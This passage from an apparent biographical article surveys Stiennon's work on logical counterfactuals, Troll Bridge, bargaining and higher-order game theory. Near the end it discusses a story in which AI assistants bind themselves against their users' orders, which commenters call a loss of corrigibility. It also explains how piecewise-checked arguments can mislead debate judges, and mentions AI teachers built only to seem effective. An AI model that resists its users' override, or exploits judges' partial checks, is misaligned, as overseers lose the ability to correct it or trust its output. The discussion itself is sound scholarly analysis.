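Stage k gives the consequences of each action for each value of Y, and stage n gives the current probability of each value. In the example, when X is false, two-boxing is now worth 1,000 and one-boxing is worth 500,000. When X is true, two-boxing is worth 1,501,000 and one-boxing is worth 1,000,000.

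Stiennon also offered a theorem that such agents do at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action, but later added a warning that the post had major flaws. The recipe for Y maximized how much Y reveals about X once the action is known, but the theorem and examples need Y alone to reveal as much as possible about X. Stiennon admitted that much also depends on which facts go into X, and that including many of them is not enough. The simpler answer to Agent Simulates Predictor does not use Y, so this flaw does not affect it. But the more ambitious method still needed someone to tell the agent what to hold fixed when it imagines acting differently.

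### Thin and thick counterfactuals

In *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* (July 2018), Stiennon addressed the question of what to hold fixed in a counterfactual. Suppose you guess heads and a coin lands tails. How would the coin have landed if you had guessed tails? The obvious answer is tails, which holds the coin fixed and varies the guess. But one could instead hold fixed "guess XOR coin", which is whether the guess and the coin differ. They did differ, so if you had guessed tails, the coin would have landed heads.

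This is absurd, but the probabilities alone do not rule it out. If the coin is fair, your guess carries no information about how the coin lands or whether you are right. With a causal model of the world, we know to hold the coin fixed. But a logical inductor gives only probabilities for combinations of statements, with no causal model of how one mathematical fact depends on another.

A thin counterfactual, in Stiennon's terms, is any formally permitted way of varying a choice, including the absurd one. In the simplest definition, each guess a has a permutation φₐ of the coin's two sides. If the agent guesses a and the result is c, the counterfactual result for guess b is φ_b(φₐ⁻¹(c)). If every permutation leaves the sides alone, changing the guess does not change the coin. If the permutation for heads swaps the sides and the one for tails does not, the formula gives the XOR answer. A thick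 counterfactual adds a standard for which way of varying the choice is right. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal account is thick, but according to Stiennon no one had yet formalized a thick concept for logical uncertainty.

One commenter suggested ranking statements by simplicity and holding the simpler one fixed, which would favor the coin over the XOR, but noted that the ranking depends on which terms one starts with. If "differs" is a basic term, the coin's result becomes the compound statement "guess XOR differs". The commenter thought people might have to accept some arbitrariness, as they do in choosing axioms. An arbitrary choice of terms would give an agent consistent answers, but there would be no reason to expect those answers to be the useful ones.

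### Choosing the counterfactual that pays best

Also in July 2018, Stiennon's *An environment for studying counterfactuals* proposed a test that rewards good counterfactuals. The agent receives an observation and a prior, a set of starting probabilities that accurately describes everything, including the agent's own behavior. It then predicts the payoffs of each action. The action with the highest expected payoff is usually taken, but a small fraction of the time an exploration action replaces it. The agent does well if it earns a high payoff and accurately predicts the result of the action taken.

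In the most interesting cases, the observation reveals whether the agent is about to explore. If the agent ignores the observation, it can use ordinary conditional probabilities, because exploration gives every action some chance, but it loses any other information the observation contains. If it updates on the observation and learns that it will not explore, the actions it won't take have probability zero, so probabilities conditional on them are undefined, as in the original problem.

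A commenter objected that exploration is a hack. In a repeated game, trying a bad-looking option can provide information that helps later, but in a single decision it only makes the probabilities well defined. The commenter wanted a theory that relied on the uncertainty an agent naturally has before it finishes thinking. Stiennon agreed that exploration was a hack but considered that a separate issue from counterfactuals, and was content to rely on exploration for the time being.

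In September 2018 Stiennon described an agent for a revised version of the test. The agent uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers randomly. The oracle lets the agent and its environment reason about each other without an infinite regress.

Each round has a hidden state and an exploration setting, which is either "none" or a particular action. Each combination of the two produces a different observation, through a code the agent does not know. A thin counterfactual here is a guess at that code. The agent can work out the exploration setting from the observation, but it cannot tell which observations share a hidden state. It therefore cannot tell which exploration rounds show what an untaken action would do in its present situation.

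Given a guess, the agent infers the hidden state from its observation. It then sets the observation aside and calculates the expected payoff of each action in that state. Exploration is independent of the state, so every action still has a nonzero probability. To choose a guess, the agent uses the prior to calculate the average payoff it would get by relying on each one, and adopts the guess with the highest average. Stiennon acknowledges that this "would" seems to need another counterfactual, but argues that the agent, being a program, comes with its own thick notion of what it would do.

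The excess optimism from choosing the most favorable guess largely corrects itself. If a guess overestimates how well some action will turn out, the agent will take that action often. The prior has to match the agent's real behavior, so it will include the disappointing results.

Stiennon proved that the agent's prediction for the action it takes is usually accurate. If ε is the probability of exploration and U_max is the largest possible payoff, the error in a normal round is below 4 × U_max × √ε with probability at least 1 − √ε. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the error is below 4% of U_max at least 99% of the time. Under another theorem, the agent is optimal, meaning that outside exploration rounds it earns as much on average as if it knew the hidden state and took the best action for it. But the proof of optimality assumes that the agent's prediction for its chosen action is exactly right, and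 the accuracy theorem shows only that it is usually close. It is safer to conclude that the agent comes near the optimum when exploration is rare.

This is a practical way to choose among thin counterfactuals within one family of problems. Stiennon had not yet found a way to express the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma in this framework and was unsure how the agent would do in that game. Stiennon returned to games between agents in 2021, with the work on higher-order agents.

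### Troll Bridge

Stiennon names two well-known problems that the September agent does not solve. One is Troll Bridge, in which an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as faulty logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Abram Demski explains the problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

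An agent that picks the action with the highest provable payoff must decide whether to cross a bridge, which a troll will blow up only if arithmetic is inconsistent. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing pays −10. If it still crossed, it must also have proved that crossing pays 0 or 10, so arithmetic would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if "crossing pays −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable without that assumption, and the agent does not cross.

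A proof-based agent's caution is understandable because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But Demski shows that an agent that weighs probabilities also refuses to cross, even if the loss from the explosion would be only 0.000001 and the agent thinks its logic is very unlikely to be faulty. One commenter argued that this reasoning is sane because an agent that crosses must have proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski replied that an agent shouldn't judge an action by first assuming that only a mad agent would take it. A chess player who reasoned that way could reject a good move because it looked mad, when it looked mad only because the player always rejected it.

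Exploration does not help, because crossing at random also counts as crossing for a dumb reason. Demski points out that exploration, like the chicken rule in the 2012 agent, keeps an agent from ruling out an action in advance. An agent needs some such mechanism to avoid the bad proofs about the $10, but an agent that has one fails at Troll Bridge.

The September framework cannot represent this problem, because its payoffs depend on what the agent does, not why. Stiennon expected the agent to avoid crossing in a modified framework. The suggested remedy was to explore at every stage of a logical inductor, so that if the troll punishes exploration at stage n, exploration at stage n − 1 succeeds. Stiennon had not worked this out.

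Demski proposed a different approach in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). An agent whose counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional ones would accept a set of bets that is sure to lose overall, so the two should agree in practice. But the agent need not calculate one from the other. If both estimates of the value of crossing start at 10, a proof within the Troll Bridge argument that crossing yields −10 would lower the conditional estimate but could leave the counterfactual one at 10. The agent would still cross, so the argument fails and there is no such proof. Demski had not yet constructed an agent that works this way.

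### Counterfactual mugging

The September agent also fails at counterfactual mugging. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the flip, an agent that would pay on tails can expect to gain $4,950, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100.

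Stiennon's agent does not pay, and Stiennon considers this a fault. The agent chooses its thin counterfactual in advance, regardless of what it observes, but it still uses the observation to infer the hidden state and then picks the best action for that state. To win, it would have to choose its action as if it had not yet seen the coin.

Updateless decision theory, the "UDT" in the title of Slepnev's post, has the agent do what its earlier self would have wanted to commit to, so it pays. According to *Alignment Newsletter 31*, this assumes the earlier self can foresee every outcome, which is impossible for an agent smaller than the world it lives in. Garrabrant had identified a related obstacle in 2017. A logical inductor has no fixed prior to return to, so no one knew how to make it ignore something it had since worked out. His everyday example is keeping a secret, which may require people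 to act the same way when they have nothing to hide. Demski's 2021 proposal does not cover counterfactual mugging either.

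## Bargaining, games between reasoning agents, and remarks on AI, 2020 to the present

The agents Stiennon wrote about in 2018 mostly had to predict their surroundings. In April 2020 Stiennon turned to negotiation, where what a player can get depends on what another will accept. *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* borrows two labels from political argument. Mistake theorists think bad policies are errors that better information or institutions could fix, while conflict theorists think they come from struggles between groups with opposed interests. Stiennon suggested that whether a person resembles a mistake theorist or a conflict theorist may depend more on their bargaining position than on their worldview.

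### Surplus and allocation

Stiennon describes each outcome of a two-player game by its surplus, meaning how close it is to the Pareto frontier, and its allocation, meaning how much it favors one player over the other. The frontier is the set of outcomes in which neither player can gain without the other losing. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, it forms the outer edge. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection lies inside the frontier, while the other three outcomes lie on it and differ only in allocation.

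In the negotiating strategy Stiennon calls mistake theory, a player proposes to maximize the surplus now and discuss its division later. In conflict theory, a player wants to settle the division first and threatens to destroy surplus to get a better share. Stiennon admitted having no good model of negotiation, but thought mistake theory suits players who expect a strong position once they reach the frontier, and conflict theory suits those who expect a weak one.

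Stiennon's political example was Proposition E, which San Francisco voters approved in March 2020. It limited new office space in proportion to new affordable housing. Supporters of affordable housing could build a little on their own, but believed they would get more by fixing the ratio early. A commenter replied that fees from office construction are a major source of money for affordable housing, so the city would end up with less of both.

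Another commenter tried the theory on two more cases and got conflicting results. If everyone became ten times richer, a poor cashier's complaints about a rich investor would carry less weight, so the cashier has reason to settle the division first, as the theory predicts. But an employer who pays women less because money is tight would lose that excuse in a richer world. Women could expect to bargain better later, so on this theory they should put growth first. The commenter didn't expect people in that position to argue that way.

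Abram Demski, who also wrote about Troll Bridge, reviewed the post and found "first" and "second" ambiguous. In John Nash's bargaining game, the players first name the threats they will carry out if talks fail, and then state their demands. To choose a good threat, a player must already have worked out which demands it would lead to. This is backward induction, in which players think about the last step first, so a rule that settles surplus first makes them think first about allocation. By the same reasoning, which reverses Stiennon's labels, someone who cares mainly about surplus should be happy to settle the allocation first, because everyone will then want as much as possible to divide.

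Demski proposed dropping the order and asking which quantity a person considers more important. In this version, mistake theorists care more about surplus, and conflict theorists care more about allocation. People who think most possible outcomes are close to the frontier will tend toward conflict theory, because one side's gain is then nearly the other's loss. One reader replied that the review had left them "properly confused" about negotiation.

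Demski's definition is clearer, but it gives up much of Stiennon's claim. Stiennon had wanted worldview to explain less, but how much people think there is to gain from cooperating is part of their worldview. Neither offered evidence beyond examples. A real test would be whether people change their stance when their bargaining position changes but their beliefs about the game do not.

### What Stiennon wanted from game theory

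Stiennon wrote the post in search of a theory of non-zero-sum games that would include counterfactual reasoning and superrationality. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should expect to choose alike, and so should make the choice that is best if everyone makes it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means they should cooperate. Stiennon did not know what superrational players should do in general, and many games put the players in different positions.

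Over the next year Stiennon wrote three posts about the 1944 book in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern largely founded game theory. *Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* (May 2020) reconstructs their argument for choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed result when one player's gain is the other's loss. The argument assumes that the opponent has accurate beliefs about the strategy it plays, but allows it any beliefs about the strategies it doesn't play. The argument does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where hurting the other player is not the same as helping oneself.

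For games with coalitions, von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed "stable sets" of outcomes. A coalition can overturn an outcome if it can secure another that is better for all its members. Some coalition can overturn any outcome outside a stable set in favor of one inside it, but no coalition can overturn one outcome in the set in favor of another. William Lucas later found a ten-player game with no stable set. In *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, Nisan (2021) repaired the definition by letting players disagree about which outcomes are plausible. The new kind of solution always exists, according to a sketched proof, but there are far too many of them. Stiennon commented that knowing the players' source code would narrow them down a lot.

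### Agents that predict each other

Stiennon took up players of that kind in *My take on higher-order game theory* (November 2021), with a grant from the Center on Long-Term Risk. (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Game Theory*, use the name for a different theory.) Each agent has accurate beliefs about its opponent, perhaps from reading its code. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each either swerves or goes straight. The agents' orders correspond to how far ahead they think:

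- An agent of order 0 predicts nothing. It swerves, because that avoids the worst outcome, a crash.
- An agent of order 1 predicts the other driver's action and makes the best reply. It goes straight if the other will swerve, and swerves if the other will go straight.
- An agent of order 2 knows that its opponent reasons in this way. It commits to going straight, and the opponent predicts this and swerves.

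Beyond order 2, Chicken becomes a commitment race, in which each driver wants to commit before the other does.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a less obvious result. Suppose you cooperate with probability p and the other player with probability q. With the 2012 payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −1, your average payoff is

pq − p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2q − p

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and the other player cooperates with probability q. Agents of order 0 and 1 defect, since a lower p is better for any fixed q. An agent of order 2 considers that its p may affect q. Cooperating with probability p beats mutual defection if it causes q to exceed p/2.

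An agent of order 3 can exploit this by committing to cooperate with probability p = 0.51q, where q is the other player's probability of cooperating. The other player's average payoff is then 2(0.51q) − q = 0.02q, which is highest when q = 1. The other player therefore always cooperates and gets 0.02, while the order-3 agent cooperates 51% of the time and gets 2 − 0.51 = 1.49. This outcome is on the Pareto frontier and gives nearly all the benefit to the order-3 agent, so in the terms of the 2020 post, thinking one step further has secured the whole surplus and a very favorable allocation.

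The trick fails if both players try it. The equations p = 0.51q and q = 0.51p both hold only when p and q are zero, so both players defect and get nothing.

### Games between equals

Stiennon says the post adds no big new ideas to an earlier one by Diffractor, the forum name of Alex Appel. In *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, Appel described a similar hierarchy of agents that act, react, exploit reactions and set up incentives for others. Appel's example for the upper levels is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can also set off a nuclear weapon, by far the worst outcome for both. One agent might plan to defect and threaten to use the weapon unless the other cooperates. At a higher level, an agent can refuse to respond to such threats so that nobody has a reason to make them.

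Appel's main difficulty was that the ladder works only when one agent is a level above the other. Two identical agents that each try to work out the other's level and go one higher never finish. Appel pointed to the metathreat hierarchy in Kosoy's *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (2015), which avoids this problem. Two agents at the same level of the hierarchy keep revising their lower-level strategies in response to each other, partly at random, until the probabilities settle. Kosoy believed that at the first level this makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but left open whether such equilibria always reach the Pareto frontier.

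Stiennon followed Kosoy's approach. When two agents are of equal order, each one's behavior must be the right response to the other's. Such a pair of behaviors is a fixed point. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If either player favored one side, the other could exploit it, so both must choose heads half the time. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

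If a player always picks heads when indifferent, no fixed point exists. Stiennon's answer to this problem is that a realistic agent calculates its beliefs to ever more decimal places and can never be sure that a probability is exactly one half. It keeps calculating until a tiny error tips it one way or the other, which could produce the even split.

To define agents of every order, let A₀ be the set of actions and let ΔX mean the probability distributions over a set X. Then

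Aₙ₊₁ = [ΔAₙ → ΔAₙ]

An agent of order n + 1 starts with beliefs about which order-n agent it will face and chooses, possibly at random, which order-n agent to become. An agent of order 1 chooses an action based on a prediction of the other's action, and an agent of order 2 chooses a way of reacting based on a prediction of how the other reacts.

Two agents a and b of order n + 1 play as follows:

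1. Find distributions c and d over order-n agents such that c = a(d) and d = b(c).
2. Draw one agent from c and one from d.
3. Repeat with these two agents until only actions are left, then work out the payoffs.

Some pairs of agents have several fixed points, so Stiennon takes the one worst for the first player, which gives a lower bound on that player's average payoff. Suppose two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma each copy the other's probability of cooperating. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then a fixed point. They might cooperate fully and get 1 each, but the lower bound for each is only 0.

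An agent of order 1 that always makes the best reply reaches a Nash equilibrium against itself. So does the obvious agent of order 2, which chooses the action with the highest payoff given how its opponent will react. Both therefore defect against their own copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the 2012 formula cooperated with its copy. Stiennon's summary still lists a Pareto-optimal outcome for games between agents of order 2. That outcome relies on a different agent, which would make the best reply to any agent of order 1 and also reach the Pareto frontier against itself.

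Stiennon promised to construct that agent in a future post, but the posts listed under Nisan on LessWrong did not include it as of May 2025. The framework can precisely describe agents that predict each other, but no one has published a construction for its most attractive result, good outcomes between equals.

### The unfinished mathematics

Stiennon called the post a work in progress. For the agents to be computable, a better approximation of an agent's beliefs has to give a better approximation of its choice. Stiennon had not settled on a definition of ΔX that ensures this and also guarantees suitable fixed points. Higher-order agents must also find fixed points themselves to predict how a game will go, and Stiennon was unsure whether they could do this without something like the reflective oracle of 2018.

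No program can always find the exact maximum over a continuous range of options, so Stiennon suggested settling for a method that favors options with higher payoffs. One such method is best-of-N sampling, which the summarization paper had used.

A commenter proposed choosing the fixed point with the highest entropy, roughly the one that spreads its probability most evenly, but also found a flaw in this approach. If a rule turns heads into a fair coin flip and leaves tails alone, the only fixed point for the probabilities is certain tails. But if you track only which results are possible, heads always remains possible. The commenter suggested working with whole sets of distributions instead, and Stiennon replied that a slightly weaker definition of a fixed point would then always pick out one solution.

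Stiennon expected the hierarchy to end in agents of infinite order, whose strategic behavior would include that of all finite-order agents. Another commenter asked whether one could add levels above these. Stiennon answered that the suggested next level already fits inside the infinite one. Dropping the requirement of computability would allow more levels, but agents at the same level would then no longer be guaranteed an equilibrium.

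### A story about taxes

In the short story *April 15, 2040* (May 2021), Stiennon imagined AI assistants that solve a bargaining problem for their users. The tax authority can no longer keep up with AI-assisted fraud. It offers to forgive past fraud if taxpayers stop cheating, and Congress agrees to keep rates reasonable. The deal takes effect if 90% of taxpayers in each bracket sign.

The narrator eventually signs, but first looks for a way to benefit without signing. The assistant offers to try for a place among the 10% who don't sign, but puts the odds at only 10%. Being smarter than other assistants doesn't help, because they all use a protocol that puts them on an equal footing, and people with weaker assistants would never have accepted anything else. The narrator can't sign and then cheat, because the assistant must prove that it will never break the agreement, even if ordered to.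 It must also attach this year's tax return, so switching to another assistant won't work.

In the afterword, Stiennon calls the story happy because everyone ends up better off and the deal is fair, but adds that a deal could have raised some people's taxes a lot and cut others'. Stiennon also says they did not know how to define fairness here or whether it is the right aim. The equal-footing protocol prevents lopsided bargains like the one the 51% strategy produces. The story does not explain how the protocol would work, and a commenter asked what would stop a smarter assistant from getting a better deal anyway.

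A more serious objection was that an assistant that can bind itself against its own user's orders is less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct or override it. Someone, apparently Stiennon, replied that making such an exception to corrigibility would be very nervous-making, and offered two safer substitutes. People could put resources in a simple device that releases them under fixed conditions, or the AI could make binding commitments that last only as long as a single action, such as a purchase. Another commenter suggested letting people override the AI if every human party to the agreement consented. None of the commenters showed that these substitutes could support a deal as large as the one in the story.

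### Short remarks on AI

Stiennon's other public remarks on AI are brief, and many respond to someone else's post. One of the clearest, in *All of Nisan's Comments*, is about whether companies will make AI safe for commercial reasons. Stiennon doubted that a product would be safe enough to avoid catastrophe just because it passed internal review and did not immediately lead to lawsuits. Stiennon therefore thought alignment would need special effort, whether a system serves one person or many.

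Stiennon also responded to the argument that alignment research is unhelpful because it speeds up deployment, an objection Christiano later answered about RLHF. Stiennon accepted the risk but thought the benefits might balance it, since companies have an incentive to release poorly aligned systems anyway and better techniques could strengthen the case for governance. In another exchange, Stiennon suggested that AI should aim to do what a person wants rather than what the person said. The other writer explained that "obedience" had meant following the spirit of an instruction, and Stiennon agreed that they had much the same goal.

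About six months after DPO appeared, Stiennon wondered why Google's Gemini still used RLHF, since DPO was simpler and apparently needed less computing power. Stiennon raised the possibility that DPO was inferior in some way, and the 2024 reproduction of the summarization paper later gave this some support.

Stiennon also gave a toy example of how an argument can mislead a judge who checks it piece by piece. Someone claims, for each cubic centimeter of Texas, that your missing earring is not there, and concludes that it is not in Texas. If the earring is in Texas, the conclusion is false, but almost any single claim you check will be true. This is a problem for methods such as debate, which rely on people checking small parts of an argument too large to check in full. Stiennon saw a similar risk that Eureka Labs, a company making AI teachers, would be tempted to build teachers that only seem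 to teach well.

In 2024 Stiennon posted two statements of OpenAI's mission, without drawing a conclusion. In 2018 the company said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2023 it said the mission was to build artificial general intelligence that is safe and benefits all of humanity. OpenAI could in principle fulfill the first by helping another developer, while the second requires it to build the technology itself.

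When Google dropped its pledges not to build weapons or technology that violates human rights, Stiennon thought the company was allowing itself to build weapons that the US government could use to threaten human rights. Stiennon did not think Google was signaling an intent to violate human rights.
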